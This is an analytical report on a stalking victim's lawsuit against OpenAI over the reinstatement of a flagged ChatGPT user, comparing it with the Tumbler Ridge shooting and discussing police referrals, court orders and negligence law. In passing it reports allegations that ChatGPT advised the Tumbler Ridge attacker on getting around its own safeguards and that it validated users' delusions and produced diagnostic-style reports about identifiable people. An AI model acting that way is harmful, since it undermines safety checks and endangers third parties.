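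In March 2026 the minister, Solomon, asked Altman to use the new criteria to recheck every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year and decide whether it should go to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). A similar review of American accounts would have included the weapons flag on Doe's ex-boyfriend, which was about six months old.

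### Warning the person in danger

OpenAI wrote in an April post that in some sensitive cases it "may contact others who are best positioned to help." That could include a potential victim, but the examples in the post are the police, a teenager's parents and a contact the user has chosen.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the last of these. Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a friend, relative or caregiver whom OpenAI may notify if it detects a serious concern about them. Constantin reports that since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their child's account over violence. Both features depend on the user having someone who will look after him. A stalker is unlikely to nominate his victim, and if he did, the nomination would probably be another way to force contact on her.

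OpenAI has good reasons to be cautious about warning people directly. It may know only the person's first name, it may have mistaken fiction for a plan, and a warning would reveal the user's private conversations to an ex-partner. A frightened recipient might also confront the user. These obstacles were substantial in August, when nobody had reported the user in the Doe case, but much smaller after 13 November, because OpenAI then had Doe's email address and a message from her identifying him as her stalker.

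Doe would have learned little from a warning about the flag alone, because the user had copied her on emails about the ban, but she did not have the contents of his chats. Other people he was targeting may not have known about the ban, which is partly why her lawyers asked the court to order notifications.

Police can also warn the person at risk, as they did in a Florida case. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today report, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old man to the FBI after he described plans to rape and kill his ex-girlfriend and told ChatGPT he would kill her before the end of the month. In May 2026 federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, and officers went to check that she was safe. She had kept many screenshots of his messages to her, including threats. In August he pleaded guilty to three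 felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

This is the closest known parallel to Doe's situation, and it shows that OpenAI's referrals can protect a stalking victim. But the Florida man named a victim and set a deadline, which would have met even the August 2025 test. No comparable message from Doe's ex-boyfriend to ChatGPT is public.

### A ban that stood and a ban that OpenAI reversed

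| | Doe case | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Type of flag | "Mass Casualty Weapons" | Violent activity |
| Human decision | Probable on the second appeal, but undocumented | Human review before the ban, and a decision not to tell police |
| Return to ChatGPT | OpenAI restored the account within a day | The attacker opened a second account |
| Outside warning to OpenAI | Doe's Notice, 76 days after reinstatement | None publicly reported |
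| Police referral | None known | None before the attack |
| Outcome | Alleged harassment and threats; arrest on other charges, which ended without a verdict | Eight people killed, and the attacker's suicide |

Doe's lawyers focus on the reinstatement, but Tumbler Ridge suggests that a permanent ban might not have protected her. Her ex-boyfriend could have opened a new account or switched to another chatbot. He also could have kept sending the reports about her that he had made before the ban. A ban would still have slowed him down, especially if she is right that his harassment depended on how many documents ChatGPT could produce.

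OpenAI should not necessarily have sent the August flag to the police. If the flagged messages were about breathing, officers would have been looking for a weapon that didn't exist. They might have noticed that the user was unwell, but would have had no particular reason to ask about Doe. Her Notice would have been a much better basis for a referral, because in it she told OpenAI whom he was harming and how.

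OpenAI also had different evidence in the two cases. In June 2025 it had the teenager's violent chats but, as far as is publicly known, no complaint from anyone who knew her, so it had to predict what she would do. In November a victim reported to OpenAI what the user was already doing.

Tumbler Ridge attracted attention because it ended in a massacre. Most people OpenAI bans for violent content presumably never attack anyone, so their cases get no coverage. Tumbler Ridge shows that banning someone without alerting police can fail to prevent a massacre, but not how often that happens.

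### The ruling on the Tumbler Ridge chats

Most of what is known about the June 2025 decision comes from OpenAI or unnamed sources, but that may soon change. The Canadian Press reported that on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, ordered the release of the attacker's ChatGPT logs. Survivors, victims' families and the British Columbia government had sued OpenAI. Harrison Dupré counted 37 suits in September, not including the province's.

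OpenAI and Altman wanted the logs kept secret. Corley found that their reasons were not compelling enough to outweigh the public's usual right to see court records. A "blanket" request was especially inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations. OpenAI cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. OpenAI also cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages, but did not show that the law covers ChatGPT.

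Judge Corley set the release for 8 December. It will exclude conversations containing advice on explosives and other weapons while the two sides work out a narrower proposal for sealing them. Corley refused to redact possible sexual content because a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

The ruling concerns secrecy and does not decide whether OpenAI should have called the police. The dates in the logs will matter most for that question. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on getting around its own safeguards. The June reviewers' decision will look much worse if this happened on the first account, since they could not have seen it on the second.

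OpenAI has also asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company may have sound legal objections, but the challenge makes it harder for outsiders to check its account of the ban.

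### Whether OpenAI helped prosecutors

Doe's lawyers have little support for their claim that OpenAI did not assist the prosecution, since neither they nor Doe would necessarily know if the company had been served with a warrant. If prosecutors never served one, OpenAI was mostly following its rules. Its policy, which took effect in the month of the user's arrest, requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives American authorities the content of chats (OpenAI, 2026). The policy makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but it was harder to argue that there was an emergency once the user was in jail.

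OpenAI complies with most such demands. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 government requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62. It disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. In the first half of 2026, which includes the whole prosecution, OpenAI received 146 requests for content, any of which could have concerned this user. These figures exclude reports that OpenAI made on its own initiative.

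The lawyers also call OpenAI "the only entity with access to the chat logs." But the user sent Doe a screenshot of his conversation list, so he had access too, and investigators might have found the chats by searching his devices. OpenAI could have volunteered information if it knew about the arrest, but the filings do not show that it knew before Doe's lawyers wrote to it in April.

### Whether OpenAI should report more people

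OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Its service has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users. OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or concerned a specific victim, as Rijo and Bot Mutiny point out. The number therefore can't show whether the looser criteria made much difference.

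Many people think even this much reporting is too intrusive. When OpenAI published its August 2025 rule, Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were "incensed" to learn the company might report them to the police. In its newsletter *Building the plane while flying it*, the privacy company Osano accepted that some mechanism was needed but asked what criteria reviewers would use, how OpenAI would train them and what legal basis it had for showing them people's data. OpenAI has since said a little about the criteria and the training, but these are still fair questions.

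Wider reporting would also lead police to investigate more innocent people. In the invented example from the discussion of false positives, OpenAI banned 50 harmless accounts along with 86 dangerous ones. If it reported every ban, about 37% of its reports would be false alarms.

Police may also receive only part of a conversation, which can mislead them. OpenAI cites the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages without the chatbot's replies. The officer who read the Florida man's messages didn't have the replies either. Without the replies, it is harder to tell a plan from a story, or to see whether the chatbot encouraged it. OpenAI could fix this by sending both sides of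 the conversation.

A visit from the police can itself be dangerous, particularly for someone in a mental health crisis. Doe's ex-boyfriend believed that powerful forces were watching him from helicopters. Armed officers at his door, asking about his private chats, would have seemed to prove him right, and he might have reacted violently. But the visit might also have got him treatment months earlier. Sending a mental health worker, where one is available, would make treatment more likely and violence less likely.

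People might also stop asking for help. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor, but he will keep quiet if he expects to be reported. Or he may use a model on his own computer, where no company can see what he types. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument for suicidal users. The argument is less persuasive when someone else's life is at risk, but it still applies, because driving dangerous people away would leave OpenAI with less to report.

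The best reply is that a massacre is so much worse than an unnecessary police visit that even a high rate of false alarms could be worth it. Suppose that one in 1,000 people banned for violent content will go on to kill eight people, and that a report gives the police a 50% chance of stopping the attack. OpenAI would then have to report 2,000 people, on average, to prevent one massacre. Counting only deaths, that would be worth doing if fewer than one report in 250 led to a death. But nearly 2,000 harmless people would also lose some privacy, and many would have a frightening visit from the police. These numbers are invented, and the answer changes a lot if only one in 100,000 is an attacker.

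OpenAI probably has enough data to replace some of these guesses. It could publish how many referrals the police found credible, how many they dismissed and how many banned users were later arrested for violence.

A wider rule would help people like Doe only if it covered stalking. In such cases, OpenAI also has a less intrusive option than calling the police. When a victim reports a user, a reviewer could search his account for her name. If the reviewer found threats, OpenAI could preserve the chats so that detectives could get a warrant for them, and advise her to go to the police. She would decide whether to involve the police, and OpenAI would not have to guess from his chats alone whether he was dangerous.

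## How did OpenAI respond to the lawsuit, and what did the court order?

On 8 April 2026, the day the criminal court ordered the user's release, Doe's lawyers asked OpenAI to close his account permanently, tell Doe if he tried to get back in, warn the police and his other targets, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI agreed to suspend the account but did little else. Doe sued the next day, and on 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended for about three weeks and give her lawyers the logs. No public report describes what happened after that.

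### OpenAI's statement

OpenAI's public response was a three-sentence statement, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) printed on 10 April. A spokesperson said that the company was reviewing the filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts." OpenAI also said it had kept training ChatGPT to get better at recognizing distress, calming conversations down and guiding people toward real-world support, and that it worked closely with mental health clinicians.

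OpenAI did not mention the flag, the reinstatement or Doe's Notice of Abuse. This omission is not an admission, since companies rarely discuss specific allegations the day after a lawsuit, and OpenAI may not yet have known why it had restored the account. But the improvements it mentioned address only part of her case. A better-trained model might have questioned the user's cure for sleep apnea, but it would not have changed how OpenAI handled his appeal or what it did with an email from his victim.

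OpenAI also wrote "accounts," and Doe's lawyers use the plural to describe what it agreed to suspend. This may be stock wording, or the user may have had more than one account. When he complained in August that he was still locked out, a support agent suggested that he did. If he had opened a second account to get around the ban, OpenAI would have had another reason to distrust him, but an old free account he had forgotten about would mean very little.

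### When OpenAI suspended the user

OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was "first informed of the situation," in the words of Bloomberg Government's report on the hearing. Doe's lawyers give a slightly different date and dispute that this was the first OpenAI had heard of the account's user.

In the application for the emergency order, Edelson PC writes that OpenAI agreed to suspend the user after learning of the application, which the firm announced to OpenAI's lawyers before 10 a.m. on 9 April. Elsewhere in the application, the firm says the account was active until Doe's lawyers "demanded action," which they first did on 8 April. Both statements could be true if OpenAI suspended him on the 8th and told Doe's lawyers on the 9th. The account's activity records would show when he was suspended.

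The one-day difference mainly affects how OpenAI looks. OpenAI was responding to a request if it acted on the 8th, and to the threat of a court order if it acted on the 9th. Doe probably faced little extra danger from ChatGPT either way, because the user's release wasn't ordered until the 8th.

The phrase "first informed" is harder to defend. Doe had named the user as her stalker on 13 November 2025, 146 days before the suspension, and an OpenAI agent had replied the next day. If "the situation" means the stalking, OpenAI's claim is false. But the wording is Bloomberg Government's paraphrase, and OpenAI may have meant the user's arrest and imminent release. The filings don't show that OpenAI knew about those before Doe's lawyers contacted it.

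On that reading, the claim is accurate but not very flattering. OpenAI suspended the user within about a day of hearing from a law firm. Doe had by then waited almost five months for a result. The lawyers had more to report than she had in November, including explicit threats and felony charges. But her own message was enough to justify looking at his account, and there is no public evidence that anyone did.

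### What Doe asked for

The application contains five requests. OpenAI had conceded some of the first two before the hearing.

| Doe's request | OpenAI's position on 9 April | Reported order of 13 April |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the user access to his account and all other OpenAI products | Agreed to suspend his accounts "pending a full review" | Accounts stay suspended until 6 May |
| Make sure he has not created new accounts | Agreed to take some steps to stop him from opening new ones | None reported |
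| Tell Doe if he tries to use ChatGPT | No commitment | None reported |
| Tell other potential victims and the police if he seems to pose a threat | No commitment | None reported |
| Preserve his chat logs and account records and give them to Doe | No commitment to hand them over | Chat logs due to Doe's lawyers by 17 April |

This account of OpenAI's position comes from Doe's lawyers, who had an interest in making it sound grudging. But they quote the words "pending a full review," which left OpenAI free to restore the account after the review. J. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the lawyers, told the San Francisco Standard, "They can always reinstate it, just like they did before," according to Hoodline's *S.F. Woman Says ChatGPT Fueled Ex’s Violent Spiral* (2026). The worry was reasonable given what happened in August, though OpenAI would have been reckless to restore the account while a lawsuit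 over its last reinstatement was pending.

The requests about warnings mattered more to Doe's immediate safety. Her lawyers wanted to know what the user was planning so that she could hire security, seek another protective order and give the police useful information. Suspending the user's account would not reveal those plans. Her lawyers also pointed out that OpenAI had just promised the Canadian government better referrals to the police, and argued that Doe was asking for no more than that. Their argument overstates the promise, since OpenAI had not offered to warn victims directly.

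Separately, the lawyers asked for early access to OpenAI's internal communications about the flag, the reinstatement and the Notice. All of these requests concerned one user, but Doe seeks much broader changes at the end of the case. According to Bloomberg Government, she wants the court to stop ChatGPT from providing therapy and producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people, and to require safeguards against reinforcing delusions.

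### The order of 13 April

Judge Harold Kahn heard the application on Monday 13 April and ruled the same day. He ordered OpenAI to keep the accounts suspended until 6 May, when the court would consider a preliminary injunction, an order that can last until trial. He also gave OpenAI four days to send copies of the chat logs to Doe's lawyers.

A California judge deciding on a temporary restraining order weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and how much she would suffer without the order, compared with what the defendant would suffer under it. The stronger she is on one factor, the less she has to show on the other. Doe's lawyers relied on her negligence claim to show that she was likely to win. On the second factor, they weighed the threats, her panic attacks and her thoughts of suicide against a burden on OpenAI that they put at "zero."

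Ordering the suspension would place little or no additional burden on OpenAI, which had already imposed it, but ordering warnings would require more. The user claimed to have spent thousands of hours with ChatGPT, so somebody would have had to read a great deal and decide which of the people he mentioned were in danger. A mistaken warning could terrify a person he had only complained about. This may be why neither Bloomberg Government nor The Volokh Conspiracy reports that Kahn ordered any warnings, although his written order may contain more than they describe.

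Giving the logs to Doe's lawyers partly made up for this, because they could look for threats themselves and pass on any they found. They also knew the user's history and had a strong reason to read carefully. But they would have to wait up to nine days after the court ordered the user's release, and they might not recognize the name of someone Doe had never met.

We can infer very little from the order about whether OpenAI was negligent in August. Because the company had so little at stake, Kahn could have granted the order on fairly modest evidence that Doe would win, and no public account gives his reasons. Neither report says that he granted access to OpenAI's internal communications.

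Jay Edelson, whose firm represents Doe, said the judge had taken less than one business day to do "what OpenAI refused to do for months." His criticism is fair for the months after November. But OpenAI had already suspended the user by the time Kahn ruled, so the order's main effect on his access was to stop the company from restoring it.

### The free-speech objection

Doe's lawyers described the test for a restraining order as a comparison of harm to the plaintiff with harm to the defendant. The user is neither plaintiff nor defendant, so his loss had no obvious place in their argument, and they did not discuss it.

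OpenAI did raise it. Eugene Volokh could not attend the hearing, but a research assistant listened and took notes. According to the notes, OpenAI argued that *Packingham v. North Carolina* was the controlling case. In that 2017 decision, the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social media sites open to children. The state was entitled to protect children, but the law restricted far more speech than it needed to, because it also kept people from reading the news, looking for work and discussing politics.

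OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Doe's ex-boyfriend. An order barring him from ChatGPT for any purpose would block the harassment, but it would also keep him from using ChatGPT to look something up. Threats are not protected speech, and defamation generally isn't either. But he also seems to have written many essays about sleep apnea, and those are protected even if every sentence in them is wrong.

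Volokh thinks OpenAI can consistently defend the user's access after cutting it off, because the First Amendment limits the government and not private companies. OpenAI can close an account because it dislikes what a customer writes, but when a judge orders it to close one, the restriction comes from the state, even though OpenAI carries it out.

Volokh cites two Supreme Court cases for this. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission pressed distributors to stop selling books it considered unsuitable for the young. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pushing insurers to drop it because of its views on guns. Under both rulings, officials can't use a private company to suppress speech they couldn't suppress themselves.

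Those cases support Volokh's claim that the First Amendment applies to the order, but they do not show that the order violates it. The officials in those cases were accused of targeting books or opinions they disliked, whereas Kahn was responding to alleged threats against a particular woman. Volokh concedes that such an emergency order may be justifiable.

*Packingham* also matches this case less closely than OpenAI suggested. North Carolina had banned everyone on its register from a whole class of websites, whether or not they had ever misused one. Kahn's order covered one man's access to one company's accounts for 23 days, and it rested on evidence that he had misused that company's product. He could still use another chatbot, search the web or post his theories online. But his position was stronger in one respect because, unlike the people on the register, he had not been convicted of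 a crime.

In principle, Kahn could have issued a narrower order that let the user keep his account but barred him from writing about Doe. OpenAI would then have had to detect every message about her, even if he called her "my ex" or gave her a false name. He had allegedly already disguised one message with Base64. A full suspension restricts more speech but is much easier to enforce.

Volokh asks whether a court could also order Google to close a person's Gmail account if the court believed the person had used it for crime. The comparison is good because Doe's ex-boyfriend needed email, or something like it, to send his reports to her family and colleagues. Most judges would probably hesitate to cut him off from email, since he would need it to deal with a doctor, a lawyer or an employer. Suspending his ChatGPT account is easier to justify because ChatGPT is less essential than email to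 most people. But Volokh's objection gets stronger as ChatGPT becomes a more ordinary way to read and write.

### The user's absence

Volokh is most concerned that the user had no chance to speak for himself. Doe has not sued the user. Her lawyers gave notice of the hearing to OpenAI's lawyers, but their application does not mention any attempt to notify him. They may not have been able to reach him in person, since Wade-Scott complained that OpenAI could help locate him. However, he had exchanged emails with both Doe and OpenAI, so someone could have tried to notify him by email.

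OpenAI was a poor substitute for the user in court. It could cite a Supreme Court case on his behalf, but it had its own reasons for not wanting judges to decide who may use ChatGPT. It also had little reason to dispute Doe's description of his behavior, because defending him would have made the company look even more careless. For instance, Doe's lawyers told the court that the chat titled "Violence list expansion" was a sign that he was planning violence. He is the person most likely to know what the list was, but he wasn't there to explain it.

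Another court had recently found the man incompetent to stand trial, so he might not have explained it well, but that is a reason to get him a lawyer rather than leave him out.

### His alleged crimes and Doe's safety

The best argument for the order is that the user had been charged with four felonies, a court had ordered him into a mental health facility, and Doe had kept a record of his threats. Volokh accepts that the state can restrict the speech of someone it has jailed or committed as part of restricting his liberty, but he doubts that a judge can do so through an emergency order in a separate case where the user is not heard.

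Even that justification had weakened by 13 April. The criminal court had ordered his release five days earlier and the charges had ended, so there was no sentence or commitment that could include a speech restriction. The finding of incompetence did not establish that he had done what prosecutors alleged or that he was dangerous.

Doe's evidence therefore matters more than his criminal record. She had sworn to months of harassment and produced copies of the reports about her. Her lawyers called it "a certainty" that he would go straight back to ChatGPT on his release. That was very likely, though not certain, given that he had once told OpenAI that access to his account was a matter of life or death.

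It is less clear how much the suspension protected her. If the user threatened Doe again after his release, as her lawyer says in Harrison Dupré's article, he probably did so without ChatGPT, because OpenAI had suspended him by 9 April. Losing access might have made him angrier, as it did in August, but it would also have made it harder for him to produce new reports about her.

A restraining order against the user would have dealt with the threats more directly. Doe had already obtained an emergency protective order, and her lawyers wanted the logs partly to help her get another one. Such an order can forbid him to contact her by any means while leaving him free to write about other things. He can also contest it before it becomes long-term. But it works only if he obeys it or the police reach him in time, so Doe had good reason to want both kinds of protection.

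A 23-day order was probably justified. It changed little for the user, since OpenAI had already suspended him, and if he was as dangerous as Doe alleges, a second reinstatement was a serious risk. A permanent court-ordered ban would be much harder to justify without giving him a hearing.

The order to produce his chat logs may have been more intrusive than the suspension because, unlike a suspension, it can't be reversed once lawyers have read the logs. The logs probably contain his medical worries and his private thoughts about many people besides Doe, and they went to the lawyers of a woman he was obsessed with. Volokh does not discuss this. Kahn may have taken the sensible precaution of limiting who could read them, but neither report mentions any limit. Doe also needed the logs more than the suspension, because they were the only good evidence of what he might do next.

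### What happened after 13 April

Kahn's order is the last publicly confirmed event in Doe's case. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of the 6 May hearing, any formal answer or motion by OpenAI, or an amended complaint. There also appears to be no public report on whether OpenAI produced the logs on time or what they contained.

The court may have issued a longer injunction on 6 May, refused one or postponed the hearing. It seems more likely that OpenAI agreed to keep the user suspended, which would have made a ruling unnecessary. OpenAI had little to gain from fighting for his access, and a contested ruling on his right to use ChatGPT would probably have attracted attention, especially from Volokh, who wrote about the case twice on 13 April and was still following lawsuits against OpenAI in June. This is only a guess based on the absence of reports, and courts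 decide many motions that nobody reports.

The case was probably still open in late May. Edelson PC (2026) listed stalking among its cases against AI companies on a page dated 27 May, three weeks after the scheduled hearing. This is weak evidence, because law firms also advertise finished cases.

It is also unclear whether Doe's case has joined the coordinated ChatGPT lawsuits. Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve cases in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, two months before Doe sued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists only those twelve. It appeared in June but came with a copy of the February order, so it can't show whether her case joined later.

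New cases do not join automatically. Murphy left out one late suit because the court had no evidence that its lawyers had given proper notice, but said the lawyers could raise the matter with the judge who took over. Other new cases evidently joined. At a hearing on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*).

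Both reports describe suits over suicide and self-harm. Doe's case doesn't fit that description, because she never claimed that her own use of ChatGPT harmed her. But it would not be the only exception, since First County Bank brought one of the original twelve for the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself. Edelson PC, which represents the estate, alleges that ChatGPT validated the son's paranoid delusions, including a conspiracy theory about his mother.

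Doe's lawyers may not have wanted to join the coordinated cases. OpenAI supported the request for coordination, which the court heard on 30 January, while the bank and Adam Raine's father, another Edelson client, opposed it. The order does not give their reasons, but delay is an obvious possibility. Murphy froze all twelve cases until a new judge was assigned, and Swift reports that the litigation could last for years. That would be a serious drawback for Doe, who told the court she was in immediate danger.

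Joining could also let Doe share the cost of investigating how OpenAI designed GPT-4o, which is an issue in many of the other suits. She would still need her own evidence about the flag, the reinstatement and the Notice, since no other plaintiff has much reason to ask for it.

Doe's lawyers may have had the chat logs since April but not been allowed to discuss them. If the logs help her case, the public will probably first learn this from an amended complaint that quotes them.

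## Could OpenAI be held liable for restoring the account?

OpenAI could be held liable, but probably not for restoring the account on 29 August 2025 alone. By then OpenAI had suspected the user of weapons activity, but as far as the filings show, nobody had complained to it about him. From 13 November it also had Doe's report that he was using ChatGPT to harass her. Her case is much stronger from that date, and her lawyers have worded their main claims broadly enough to cover the period before it too.

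They bring six claims in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*:

- negligent entrustment, for giving ChatGPT to someone likely to misuse it
- negligence, for OpenAI's design of GPT-4o, the reinstatement and its handling of Doe's report
- strict product liability for a defective design
- strict product liability for failing to warn of the product's risks
- negligent failure to warn
- violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by practicing psychology without a license

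Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to show that a defective product harmed her, but not that its maker was careless. Doe could bring both her strict liability claims even if OpenAI had never banned the user. The unfair competition claim is also mostly about what ChatGPT wrote. Attorney Nathan Mubasher told the Daily Journal that the theory about fake clinical reports was the "most legally viable novel theory" in the complaint, and that he knew of no case testing it against an AI company.

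The reinstatement matters most to the claims for negligent entrustment, negligence and negligent failure to warn. Doe's lawyers bring these claims against all five defendants, including Sam Altman, but they don't allege that Altman had any part in restoring the account.

### Negligent entrustment

In the usual example, a man lends his car to a friend he knows is drunk, and the friend hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian can sue the lender as well as the driver. She has to show that the lender controlled the car and knew or should have known the driver was unfit, and that this unfitness helped cause the accident. Courts have applied the same reasoning to guns.

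OpenAI's position is worse than the car lender's in one way, because it could cut off the user at any moment, while the lender can't stop the car once his friend has driven off. Doe's lawyers use this by pleading that OpenAI had a duty of care in deciding whether to "provide, restore, or continue access." Under that wording, OpenAI entrusted ChatGPT to the user again each day it left his account open. A court might reject this, because the claim traditionally depends on what the lender knew when he handed over the keys. But if the user was still paying for Pro each month, OpenAI handed over access again after Doe's report.

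It is less clear that anyone can "entrust" a chatbot. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, describes negligent entrustment as supplying a "chattel," or movable object, to someone likely to use it in a way that risks physical harm. ChatGPT is not a movable object. The closest ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations on Character AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. According to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026), Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled in May 2025 that the app may count as a product. But Conway was only deciding whether the suit could continue, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open because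 the case settled.

OpenAI can also argue that ChatGPT is more like a printer than a car. Few people would sue a shop for selling a printer to a man who then printed lies about his ex-girlfriend. Doe's lawyers can reasonably reply that a printer doesn't compose the lies or tell its owner that he is right. But this reply depends on their criticism of how OpenAI designed GPT-4o, so the entrustment claim is less independent of the design claims than it looks.

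The hardest part of holding OpenAI liable for the August reinstatement is showing that it knew of the danger to Doe. Suppose a rental company takes back a car because it suspects the driver of smuggling explosives, decides it was mistaken and returns the car, and the driver then uses it to follow his ex-girlfriend. The company had no warning of the danger to her. If she calls the company, names the driver and describes what he is doing, it can no longer claim it had no warning. The flag on the user's account was like the suspicion about explosives, and it may have been false. In November, Doe gave OpenAI the equivalent of the ex-girlfriend's call.

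Her lawyers can answer that OpenAI should have known in August, because the account probably already contained reports about her. This argument depends on how much of the account a careful reviewer would have opened when checking a weapons flag.

### Whether OpenAI owed Doe a duty

To win on negligence, Doe has to prove that OpenAI owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her actual damage. Edelson PC bases the duty mainly on *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol*, a 2001 California Supreme Court decision. An officer had stopped a speeding car and directed it to a highway median, where a truck drifted out of its lane and hit it. The court held that the officer owed the people in the car a duty not to expose them to unreasonable danger from other drivers.

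The firm also cites *Carlsen v. Koivumaki* (2014), in which a man who had been drinking fell from a cliff and sued his companions. It argues that OpenAI likewise put Doe in a "position of peril."

The comparison with *Lugtu* is imperfect. The officer chose where the car would stop and was dealing directly with the people in it. OpenAI had no dealings with Doe before November, and the user was already harassing her when OpenAI restored his account.

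California courts distinguish between creating a danger and failing to protect someone from it. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the sport's governing body and the US Olympic Committee. The California Supreme Court confirmed that people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from harm by someone else, unless they helped create the danger or have a special relationship with the victim or the attacker.

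Much depends on how a court describes the reinstatement. Doe's lawyers can argue that OpenAI took a dangerous tool away from the user and then chose to give it back, which is an act rather than a failure to help. OpenAI can argue that it only returned him to the position of every other customer. Suppose a bartender takes a man's car keys, thinking he is drunk, and then gives them back. The bartender has helped create the danger if the man is drunk, but has corrected a mistake if he is sober, even if he then drives to his ex-girlfriend's house and threatens her. OpenAI's reason for restoring the account therefore matters to whether it owed a duty, as well as to whether it breached one.

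A court can refuse to impose a duty if the burden would be too great, even when the defendant helped create the danger. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and a duty to everyone they might hurt would be enormous. Such a duty could also discourage monitoring, because a company that never looked for weapons activity would have no flags for a plaintiff to cite. Doe's lawyers try to avoid this problem by pleading that OpenAI "knew or should have known" of the danger, a standard that would also cover a company that chose not to look.

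A narrower duty would be easier to justify. A court could hold that once a victim names a user and describes how he is using the service against her, the company must reasonably check his account. This duty would apply to far fewer accounts, and each check would usually take a few minutes. Rinkerman reports that in *Garcia*, Judge Conway found the alleged duty sufficient for a negligence claim. That helps Doe a little, but the victim in that case was the app's own user, and Florida law applied.

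OpenAI's reply to Doe might itself create a duty. Someone who offers help he didn't owe can be liable if he provides it carelessly and the other person has relied on him. An OpenAI agent told Doe that the company was carefully reviewing her information. Her lawyers quote this reply but don't claim that she gave up any other protection because of it, which they would probably need to do.

### Breach

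The two outside lawyers the Daily Journal interviewed disagree about Doe's prospects, partly because they focused on different elements of the case. Mubasher focused on the decision to restore the account, which he found "significantly harder to defend" than the chatbot's behavior. Robert Tauler, founder of the law firm Tauler Smith, doubted that Doe could prove causation. Both could be right, since the decision could be hard to defend and still not have caused the harm to Doe.

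Mubasher's point is a strong one to put to a jury, because jurors don't need to understand how a language model works to judge a person who cleared a man flagged for mass casualty weapons. But Mubasher assumed that a human made the decision with full information, which Doe has not documented. If the reviewer read the flagged messages and found only essays about breathing, there was probably no breach, whatever the user did later. If the messages were ambiguous and nobody with the right expertise checked them, a jury could reasonably call the decision careless, because keeping the account closed for a few more days would have done little harm.

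The breach is easier to see in November, when OpenAI could have checked Doe's report quickly and its own rules prohibited the conduct she described. A company that breaks its own rules isn't automatically negligent, but jurors can treat those rules as evidence of what it considered reasonable.

*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* describes OpenAI's inaction after Doe's report, like its reinstatement of the account, as a "human decision." But if her report sat unread in a support queue, OpenAI may not have made a decision. That could still be negligent, but it would make punitive damages harder to win. California requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages. A company generally owes them for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it or approved it, so a junior reviewer's mistake would not be enough.

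### Whether a ban would have stopped him

Tauler called causation "very attenuated" and the claims "perhaps a bridge too far." He was talking about the whole complaint, in which Doe's lawyers trace her injuries to OpenAI's design choices in 2024. Their argument about the reinstatement has fewer steps: OpenAI gave the user his account back, he used it to produce more material about Doe, and he became more threatening. They have to show that the reinstatement was a "substantial factor" in her injuries. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but it doesn't qualify if she would have suffered the same harm without it.

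Much of the harm came before OpenAI restored the account. In November, Doe complained of seven months of harassment, and almost two-thirds of that time had passed by the reinstatement. The report she singled out may also be older than the reinstatement. Its score matches the one in the "Strict Mode" report that the user linked to in an email to OpenAI about two days after getting his account back. He was complaining at the time that he was still blocked, so he had probably made the report before the ban, and a permanent ban would not have stopped him from sending it to people.

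Doe's ex-boyfriend could also have opened a new account if OpenAI had not restored his old one, and he would have been highly motivated to do so. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first. Families suing over that shooting cite OpenAI guidance explaining how a user can register again, according to Particle News' *Families of Tumbler Ridge Victims Sue OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

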